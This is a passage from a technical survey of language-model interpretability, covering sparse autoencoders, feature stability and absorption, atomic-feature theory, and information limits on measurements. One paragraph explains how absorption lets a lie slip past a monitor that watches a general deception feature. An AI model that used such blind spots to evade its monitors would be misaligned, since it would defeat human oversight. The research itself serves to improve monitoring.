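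*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies the philosophy of science to interpretability and treats the habit of enlarging dictionaries or activating more features without a clear justification as a sign of ad hoc explanation. The paper favours judging an SAE by description length, the number of bits needed to state its description of the activations. Naming one feature takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,000 features and about 20 in a dictionary of a million, so a larger dictionary is better by this measure only if fewer active features or better reconstruction offset the extra bits. The measure penalises splitting features needlessly, but a short description may still omit a small difference that decides the output.

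### Recurring states of a whole population

Clustering groups entire activation patterns instead of breaking them into directions. The common k-means method places the centres to minimise the average squared distance from each pattern to its nearest centre. With two centres, it groups A with B and C with D in the example, at an average squared distance of 1. Grouping the patterns by answer would give 100. Clustering therefore preserves the same distinction as PCA here, and separating the answers within each language would take four clusters.

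Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that one can test a clustering by using the output for a typical member of a group to predict the output for the rest of the group. They consider clustering a simple, falsifiable kind of explanation, but one that does not describe the causal steps inside the network.

A related approach borrows from the psychology of chunking, the human tendency to group recurring patterns into units. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses three procedures to look for activation patterns that recur across a population of neurons.

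**Discrete sequence chunking**, a method for small networks, clusters the values of each neuron separately, which turns every activation pattern into a string of cluster numbers. It then repeatedly merges strings that often follow one another, so a chunk can cover several time steps. The method was applied to recurrent networks, which update a hidden state with each new input. These networks were trained to predict the next letter in artificial sequences. A lookup table from strings to letters identified the input perfectly on test data.

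In one experiment, the sequences contained the words ABCD, CDAB and AB, separated by runs of E. The letters CD are followed by E at the end of ABCD, but by AB at the start of CDAB. The trained network passed through a more varied set of chunks than an untrained one, which suggests that training had created separate states for the same letters in different contexts. A partition by future behaviour would require these separate states, though the number of chunks alone doesn't prove that they match one.

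**Population averaging** is for larger networks and needs labels. To find the state for "cheese", it averages the activation patterns at every occurrence of the word and keeps only the neurons that stay within a set tolerance of their own average. Suppose three occurrences give the patterns (2.0, −1.0, 3.0), (2.1, −0.9, −2.0) and (1.9, −1.1, 0.5). The averages are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.2 keeps the first two neurons and drops the third. A new pattern belongs to the state if

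|*h*ₛ − *a*ₛ|² / *n* ≤ Δ,

where *h*ₛ and *a*ₛ are the new and average values of the selected neurons, *n* is the number of neurons in the layer, and Δ is the largest such deviation in the training examples. The procedure tries 40 tolerances and keeps the one that best detects the word with few false alarms.

This rule selects steady neurons rather than distinctive ones. A neuron with a value of 2.0 for every word in the language would be selected, although it provides no information about cheese. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may also blur together the different states a word has in different contexts.

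**Unsupervised chunk discovery** needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of whole patterns, called chunks, and assigns each observed pattern to the chunk with the smallest angle to it, ignoring the pattern's length. Training adjusts the chunks to make these angles as small as possible. The researchers learned 2,000 chunks for each layer of the language model LLaMA-3-8B from sentences in Jane Austen's *Emma*. In early layers, similar types of token, such as commas, activated similar chunks, but these diverged in later layers.

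Population averaging detected the words "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in every layer of LLaMA-3-8B, and did so better overall than the individual SAE features that responded most to them. The comparison somewhat favours population averaging, because it could use the labelled examples to combine many neurons. The researchers also tested the method on the 100 most frequent English words and on models with other designs (T5-small, RWKV and Mamba). To test story structure, they used 20 stories about buying and eating food and 13 that broke this pattern. The resulting state was active at the ends of sentences in new stories with the same structure, but not in the controls.

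Wu, Alaniz and colleagues tested whether the states influence the output by setting the selected neurons to their average values at one position in a prompt. Inducing the "cheese" state this way biased LLaMA-3 towards text about cheese, and setting the same neurons to zero could make it avoid the word. In the recurrent network, replacing the hidden state with the one for A, B or C and then giving the network the next letter in the sequence reliably produced the prediction for the new state. The LLaMA-3 results show that inducing a state can influence the topic of the output, but not that the network represents that topic with exactly this group of neurons.

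### The second selection

Training an SAE produces thousands to around a million features, more than anyone can inspect, so researchers select again, based on how each feature responds to text or affects the output. The common filters all tend to favour features that are easy to name.

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to read the passages where it is strongest. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on each of 20 mentions of Paris and strength 2 on each of 2,000 mentions of other capitals. The top 20 passages all mention Paris, so a researcher would name the feature "Paris". Yet its total strength is 200 on Paris and 4,000 on the other capitals. Reading only the strongest examples can therefore make a feature look narrower and more consistent than it is.

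Automatic descriptions extend this method to whole dictionaries. One language model reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. This test can be too easy when a feature is rarely active. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. The second model can then get a perfect score by always predicting "inactive", even if the description mentions only Socrates.

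They instead ask the judge to rank three examples with low, medium and high strength. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the features with the largest shares of total strength, and 64.1% for the rest. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The difference between the two groups is small and did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs, but it means keeping only well-described features would remove slightly more of the features that contribute most to the SAE's description.

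Short descriptions also suit some properties better than others. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering language models towards them, reports that automatic descriptions often concern individual tokens and miss more abstract properties. A step in a long argument, unlike a word, may not be visible in an excerpt. A good description score also does not show that the features reflect learned computation, since Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAEs for networks with random weights sometimes score about as well as those for trained networks.

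Attribution keeps the features that contribute most to a chosen output. A common estimate multiplies a feature's strength by the change in output for each additional unit of strength. The researcher has to specify the output, which is easiest for a single word or answer, so attribution tends to keep features that immediately affect something easy to name. It can also miss redundant features. Suppose the output is *a* + *b*, capped at 1, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features and both equal 1. A small change in either leaves the output at 1, so both features get an attribution of zero, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

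The last filter is steering effect. To set feature *i* to a chosen strength α, Jørgensen and Hansen change only that feature's contribution and keep the reconstruction error:

*h*′ = *h* + (α − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

In the experiments, a language model then judged whether the resulting text contained the topic in the feature's label. This test favours features that introduce a recognisable subject over features that affect, say, the order of an argument. Even for topics, the judge sometimes gave zero to text on the right subject or a closely related one.

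### Comparisons with simpler methods

AxBench compares the selection rules on the same concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues used 500 feature descriptions as concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they collected 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The detection score below is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a judge's ratings for concept, fluency and instruction-following. LoRA, which retrains a model through a small set of added weights, was tested only on steering.

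| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature with labelled texts instead of its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from how the feature was chosen from the dictionary. Choosing it with labelled texts did not improve steering. Probes and differences of means also detected concepts equally well but steered differently, so a good direction for detecting a concept isn't always good for producing it. The principal component came only from texts that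 contained the concept, so its criterion did not measure how those texts differ from others. The high score for word counts suggests that many test concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from SAEs by changing how they labelled the features. They compared feature activity in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They excluded rare tags and features that scored low on expected steering ability, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA result from AxBench on several sites, but remained below prompting. Dropping the steering criterion reduced performance only modestly, and SAEs with more active features did about as well.

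The result partly answers AxBench by showing that SAEs contain features that steer well. It doesn't show that a typical feature steers well, because the researchers selected the best matches. Prompting also did better with the researchers' new labels than with the original descriptions, possibly because the new labels were simpler.

A simple method also did much better at controlling a model's output language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that differences of means scored 84.5 on a Llama model's original activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

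*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines and logical entailment. It compares probes trained on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes with five standard methods applied to the original activations. When both used the last token, SAE probes beat the best alternative only 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use the strongest activation across all tokens, but fell to 8.7% when the alternatives could also use all tokens. SAEs had no consistent advantage when there were few examples, the classes were unequal in size or some labels were wrong.

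Individual features also had misleading names or a narrower range than their names suggested. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected Italian subjects with a score of 0.989 on AxBench's scale, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. A third scored 0.82 at separating AI-written from human text, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The feature helped the researchers notice this flaw in the dataset, though an ordinary probe would have revealed it too.

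### Features and the units of the computation

"Feature" can mean a property we can read from the activations and change with a sensible effect, or a variable in the algorithm the network carries out. Finding a feature in the first sense does not show that it is one in the second. A small example shows why the SAE criterion in particular may select features that aren't variables the network uses.

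Suppose a network receives pictures of red or blue cubes and eggs and names each object with one of four words. One layer represents colour along one axis and shape along another, and the next layer combines the two to choose the word. Other details, such as a furry surface, change the activations slightly. For 20 pictures, we can describe the layer with any of at least three dictionaries. Let *e* be the average squared error from ignoring the other details.

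| Dictionary | Features | Active per picture | Reconstruction error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | red, blue, cube, egg | 2 | *e* + 2λ |
| Objects | red cube, blue cube, red egg, blue egg | 1 | *e* + λ |
| Pictures | one for each of the 20 pictures | 1 | λ |

The SAE criterion ranks the properties, colour and shape, last, although we designed the network to use them. The objects score best when the dictionary has room for only four features, and a separate feature for each picture scores best when it has room for 20. A wider dictionary can therefore improve both reconstruction and sparsity while its features match the algorithm's variables less closely.

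The property and object dictionaries sort the pictures into the same four groups, but they allow different predictions. Only the property dictionary has features for colour alone, so we can replace "red" with "blue" in it without changing the shape. If the sample contained no blue eggs, only the property dictionary could describe one.

A description can be useful without containing the network's own variables. If the network treats all red eggs alike, a tester can check its behaviour one group at a time instead of one picture at a time. For facts that a network has memorised, such as the birthdays of celebrities, a feature for each item may be the right level of detail, since no shorter rule would produce them. But the tester has to check that the network treats the members of a group alike. A furry surface may not change the answer for any of the 20 pictures but still change it for a new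 one whose colour is hard to make out.

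## Whether learned feature sets agree and are complete

The pictures of cubes and eggs allowed three reasonable dictionaries, and we knew which one matched the network only because we had designed the network. We don't have that knowledge for a trained language model, and researchers disagree about whether a correct dictionary exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into others). They argue that SAEs do not find such a list. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a theory in which the list exists and larger SAEs recover more of it.

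Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recall that some researchers hoped to list every feature of a model and then verify safety properties, such as that the model never lies. An incomplete or arbitrary list could not support such a guarantee.

### Two runs on the same data

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. An SAE's features have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of two runs' features with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the features once by the directions that rebuild the activation pattern and once by the weights that detect each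 feature. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30% in Llama 3 8B. The share of features with a match in at least one other SAE rose only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

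Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish these citations.

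In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often the same features recur. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, defined as a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. Many had a match in almost every SAE, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

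Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable features from the SAE's reconstruction, or four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

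An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, because two runs can divide the same region of activation space differently. For example, one SAE might have the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which are also perpendicular and of length 1. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature from one set and a feature from the other is 0.67, so a matching threshold of 0.7 would count no features as shared.

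GPT-2's unstable features behaved somewhat similarly. The individual features did not match across runs, but directions computed from one run's unstable features approximated those of other runs well. The region they shared had an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from known features confined to a few dimensions. Their SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features, so a real feature can fail to reappear in another run.

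### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with a procedure they call SAE stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An SAE's output is the sum of its features' contributions, so they can add a feature from the larger SAE and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the smaller SAE already has an equivalent feature, the reconstruction usually gets worse because the same information is counted twice. For example, if a pattern has strength 3 along some direction and both features contribute 3, the sum is 6 and the squared error along that direction rises from 0 to 9. In such cases, they replace the old feature, or a group of related ones, with the corresponding features from the larger SAE.

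One comparison used SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, both trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. One feature in the larger SAE responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The table gives the average squared reconstruction error on text where this feature was inactive and on text where it was active.

| SAE | "make sure" inactive | "make sure" active | Increase |
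|---|---|---|---|
| 768 features | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 features | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both SAEs had higher error on text with the phrase, but the smaller one's error rose twice as much. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, and the results for these followed the same pattern on average. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half the gap in error between the two SAEs.

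The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and no size in the study was clearly large enough, since going from 49,152 features to 98,304 still lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.14. These results show that a dictionary of a given size omits features. They don't show that a complete list is impossible, because small dictionaries would miss some features even if the list were fixed.

### Specific features that replace general ones

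Larger dictionaries also reorganise what smaller ones contain. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a broad one, as when features for algebra and geometry replace a feature for mathematics. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a property that anyone can check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. This split does little harm because the two features together still cover all words that start with L.

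In other cases, the general feature misses some examples. Another SAE for the same model had a feature that was active on most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But the feature was inactive on "short", even though a probe on the original activations detected the initial S. The SAE also had a feature for the word "short", whose direction included a small component along the probe's "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong on this word, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information.

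Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. To test whether the absorbed component mattered, they set the "short" feature to zero while the model named the word's first letter. The model's preference for S over other letters dropped sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another. In an artificial example with four features, a general feature was active on 25% of patterns and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Two unrelated features were active on 5% each. An SAE that learned these four features separately would average 0.40 active features per pattern. The trained SAE instead switched the general feature off whenever the specific one was active and added the general feature's direction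 to the specific one. This reduced the average to 0.35 while still reconstructing every pattern. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it only counts cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. The measure also fails in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already copied the first-letter information to another position. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with an explicit hierarchy of features, still uses the first-letter test.

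Absorption turns specific features into mixtures. Leask and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 SAE instead of on activation patterns. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used an average of about four to describe each direction. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last of these if the Einstein feature had absorbed the feature for its first letter.

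To test whether the decompositions made sense, a language model was given the descriptions of a feature's components and had to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that the large SAE combines features that the small one represents separately.

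The meta-SAE's decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variance of the feature directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie outside the six components. A network could also have a real Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for science and Germany because all three often matter in the same texts. The result shows that features of large SAEs have internal structure, but it does not show whether the network uses the whole features or their components.

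### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from one postulate. For every input *x*, the representation is

*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + … + *z*ₘ(*x*)*a*ₘ, with *m* = *M*,

where *M* is the total number of features, each strength *z*ᵢ(*x*) is zero or positive, and at most *K* strengths are above zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that a combination of up to 2*K* of them never comes close to cancelling out. This makes the strengths recoverable. If two different lists of at most *K* active features gave the same representation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2*K* directions that cancels exactly. The three directions 120 degrees apart, from the earlier example of superposition, meet the condition for *K* = 1 but not for *K* = 2, since all three together cancel.

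Their uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that describes every representation exactly. Any such dictionary needs at least *K* active features. One with fewer than *M* features in total needs at least 2*K* active features for some inputs, and one with the same *M* and *K* must be the same dictionary, except possibly for the order of its features. Peng and colleagues call the features atomic for this reason. The theorem requires rich inputs, meaning that every combination of *K* features occurs and that the strengths vary freely within each combination.

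The theorem does not apply to the picture example, where object features such as "red cube" scored better on the SAE criterion than properties such as "red". That example fails the richness condition because red never occurs together with blue and the strengths never vary. Leask and colleagues use a similar example of coloured shapes to argue that large SAEs tend to learn compounds. If the strengths varied in the picture example, a single "red cube" feature would not be enough, because its one strength couldn't describe both a pattern with 3 units of red and 1 of cube and a pattern with 1 of red and 3 of cube.

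A real SAE is too small to hold every feature and never rebuilds its input exactly. Peng and colleagues deal with this in what they call the recovery principle. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs where atomic feature *i* is active, and rank the features from most to least common. For an SAE with *m* features, let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all features after the *m*-th. An SAE with the right number of active features and nearly the best possible error recovers feature *i* whenever

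*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*),

where *C* does not depend on the size of the SAE. Enlarging the SAE reduces *T*(*m*), so the guarantee extends to rarer features without losing the common ones. The principle also assumes that no feature always occurs together with another. If every tree stood beside a pavement, one combined feature would do as well as two.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the shares fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of *m*. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 features makes the SAE 32 times larger but raises the guaranteed number only about 5.7 times. SAEs did much better than the guarantee in simulations, so the bound may be loose.

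Another theorem covers families in which a specific feature always implies a general one. For these, a large enough SAE has features with nearly the same pattern of activity as the general feature and each specific one, although the theorem doesn't determine their exact directions. The artificial example of absorption doesn't contradict this, because it makes different assumptions about strength. Suppose a word has strength *p* for "starts with S" and *c* for "short". An SAE can add the general direction to the "short" feature, which then supplies *c* of the strength *p* and leaves *p* − *c* for the general feature.

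| *p* | *c* | Left for the general feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | it can switch off |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | it must stay on |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | impossible, since strengths can't be negative |

Chanin and colleagues gave every active feature a strength of 1, so absorption always required one fewer feature. Peng and colleagues let the strengths vary, and absorption could then no longer reconstruct every pattern. It still has an advantage when the strengths of the two features keep a fixed ratio. The ratio may often be nearly fixed for a word and its first letter, since "short" always starts with S.

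### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, a Gemini model and Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which search engines use to find related texts. The researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes on embeddings of about 90 million texts, doubling the number of features from 512 up to 131,072.

The recovery principle implies that many features of a small SAE should persist in all larger ones. Among the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. The shares were lower at other sizes, such as 48.5% and 38.9% at 32,768 features. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

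The principle also implies that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues split their sources in two ways, at random and by whether a source drew on Wikipedia, and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on each part and on the full collection. Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis (PCA), the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. PCA is a weak baseline here because its directions must all be perpendicular, so changing one forces changes in others. Still, the comparison shows that similar data alone don't make every method find the same directions.

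The last prediction is that general features that disappear as an SAE grows should return once it has room for both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested this with word beginnings, places and biological classification. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features detected categories best at every level. As an example from the Gemini SAEs, the next table shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the best feature for "starts with a".

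| Dictionary size | Active per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, the separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" each absorbed part of the general direction. Peng and colleagues compare such mixtures to molecules. A small SAE has one molecule for the whole family, a medium one has a molecule for each pair of general and specific features, and a large one has the individual features, or atoms.

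The largest SAEs also had four times as many active features as the smaller ones, so the return of the general feature can't be attributed to size alone. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features too, the dip at middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features. The persistence result depended less on the number of active features. Raising it from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-feature SAEs lowered the persisting share to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

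A threshold of 0.7 is also lenient for a theory of atoms. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so it would count as a match for either. Features with similar directions can also be active at different times. The general feature in the middle row of the table points mostly in the same direction as the one in the bottom row, but it is inactive on most words that start with "ab". When Peng and colleagues compared patterns of activity instead of directions, 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features persisted at 4,096.

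Using embedding models also limits the results, because an embedding has to summarise a whole text, while a single residual-stream vector in a chat model does not. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test. They embedded questions such as which continent a city is in, because no SAE could reliably identify continents from embeddings of place names alone.

### Which findings conflict

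The figures for agreement between separate training runs all use a threshold of 0.7. They seem contradictory mainly because they come from different models, kinds of SAE and dictionary sizes.

| Activations | Dictionary size | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | several | 94% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 75% |
| Pythia 160M, feed-forward layer | 32,768 | 42% |
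| Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | 131,072 | 30% |
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |

The 94% comes from Leask and colleagues, who compared SAEs of equal size. Their SAEs limited activity with a penalty, while the others in the table were TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on strength agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also required agreement on the detecting weights, which the other studies did not.

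Peng and colleagues, who defend atomic features, also find in their Gemini results that larger SAEs agree on a smaller share of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude from this trend that SAEs diverge as they grow. But in the Gemini SAEs, the number of matched features rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 as the share falls. This fits the recovery principle, under which the rarest features of any SAE are the least reliable. It also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features are active less often.

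The disagreement is about the features without a match. According to the atomic theory, they are mixtures that should separate into stable features in a larger SAE that allows enough active features. But if many features share a region with too few dimensions to tell them apart, as in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, a larger SAE may keep dividing the region differently in each run. Such crowding may also violate the postulate, because too many directions in too few dimensions can cancel out.

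Findings on word beginnings also conflict. In the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, whereas the Gemini SAEs recovered general features best at the largest sizes. Both studies found that allowing more active features helps, so part of the difference may come from sparsity. Settling the rest would require an experiment on residual streams with much larger SAEs and a suitable number of active features, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell what number is suitable for a real model.

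### Atomic for the purpose of explanation

Zhang and Wang use "atomic" in a different sense. Their atomic interpretable units are the units to which an explanation assigns responsibility without dividing them further. The choice of suitable units depends on the concepts the explanation is about, and the framework doesn't assume that the network is built from those units. "Einstein" could be a unit in an explanation of how a model answers questions about physicists, even if the Einstein direction contains components for Germany and science.

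Zhang and Wang derive five requirements for a set of features. Every concept should have a feature, no concept should have more than one, each feature should stand for only one concept, no feature should be permanently inactive, and few features should be active on any one input. A set of features could meet all five and still fail to describe the network's computation, because later layers may not use those features. Zhang and Wang therefore call the requirements necessary but not sufficient for causal explanations.

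They also object to average scores that weight every feature equally. A feature's dominance on an input is its strength divided by the total strength of all active features. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total strength, and in some cases more than 30%. An error about one of these features therefore distorts far more descriptions than an error about a rare one.

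Dominance also complicates the advice to choose the right sparsity. Among the GPT-2 Small SAEs, dominance was greater when fewer features could be active in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. Zhang and Wang ask whether a stricter limit separates features into finer units or only suppresses the weaker ones. The a-words suggest a strict limit can also produce mixtures.

### States described by lists of active features

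If we describe a state by its active features, which patterns count as the same depends on the dictionary. In the Gemini SAEs with 512 and 131,072 features, a "starts with a" feature would usually be active for both "apple" and "about", while in the SAE with 2,048 features it would usually be active for neither. A claim that two texts share this coarse state therefore has to specify both the dictionary and the feature.

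Requiring the whole list of active features to agree is much stricter than requiring most of them to agree. Suppose a state has 64 active features and each has a 99% chance of having a counterpart in another dictionary, independently of the rest. The chance that all 64 have one is about 53%. If each had a 75% chance, 48 would have counterparts on average, but all 64 almost never would. These figures are only illustrative, because real features are not independent and frequently active ones are more stable. A feature and its counterpart may also be active on different inputs.

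Absorption also means that an inactive feature is weak evidence that the property is absent. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and a narrower one for lying about prices. If the narrower feature has absorbed the general one, a seller's lie about a price will not activate "deception". A monitor that watches only the general feature would miss the lie, even though the information is present in the activations and a probe might detect it. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on SAE features to detect deceptive behaviour.

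One remedy is to use only features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE of the original size with the most stable ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its features had become less stable. This suggests that the unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. A dictionary restricted to stable features would give more repeatable state labels but might lose rare distinctions.

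For a group of unstable features, it may be better to record where the activation pattern lies in the region they share. In the three-dimensional example, the pattern (1, 0, 0) activates one feature of the first SAE. Its readings on the second SAE's features are 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33, so two of them would be active. The two SAEs thus give different lists of active features for the same position in the three-dimensional space. Recording the position avoids an arbitrary choice between dictionaries, but someone still has to decide where in that space one state ends and the next begins before a position can be given a state label.

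## What an incomplete set of measurements can fix

A position in a shared region, a list of active features or a handful of neurons always leaves out part of the activation pattern. Such a measurement can still determine the state label if the missing part would not change it.

### The condition for fixing a label

Let *m*(*x*) be the measurements taken on an activation pattern *x*, and *L*(*x*) its state label. The measurements fix the label exactly when, for all patterns *x* and *y* under consideration,

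*m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) implies *L*(*x*) = *L*(*y*).

The measurements partition the patterns into groups with identical results, and they fix the label only if all patterns in each group have the same label. A single pair of patterns with equal measurements and different labels shows that they don't. If the measurements do fix the label, adding more measurements can't change that, but adding more patterns can, because a new pattern may match an old one on every measurement and still have a different label.

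If the patterns have probabilities, we can write this condition as H[*L* | *m*] = 0, which means that the measurements leave no uncertainty about the label. This version ignores patterns of probability zero, so it depends on the data as well as on the network.

Real measurements usually leave some uncertainty. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts it into a minimum error rate. Let ε be the share of patterns for which the best possible guess from the measurements is wrong. For a label with *k* possible values,

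H[*L* | *m*] ≤ −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) + ε log₂(*k* − 1).

The last term is zero for a label with two values. If 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain about such a label, ε must be at least 0.11, so any classifier that uses only these measurements gets at least 11% of the labels wrong. With the same 0.5 bits, even the best classifier can be wrong up to 25% of the time. It reaches that limit when the measurements settle the label for half of the patterns and leave both values equally likely for the other half, which averages to 0.5 bits. If the label has ten possible values and one bit of uncertainty remains, the error rate is at least 13.5%.

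### An omitted feature that reverses the label

Suppose a network processes product reviews. Feature *a* is 1 if the wording is positive, and feature *b* is 1 if the review is ironic. Ironic praise is unfavourable and ironic criticism is favourable, so the label "favourable" is *L* = *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1. A monitor that measures only *a* and predicts *L* = *a* is wrong on every ironic review and right on all the others, so its accuracy is the fraction of reviews that are not ironic.

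| Share of ironic reviews | Wrong guesses | Uncertainty left, H[*L* given *a*] |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0 bits |
| 1%, whatever the wording | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 50%, whatever the wording | 50% | 1 bit |
| all | 100% | 0 bits |

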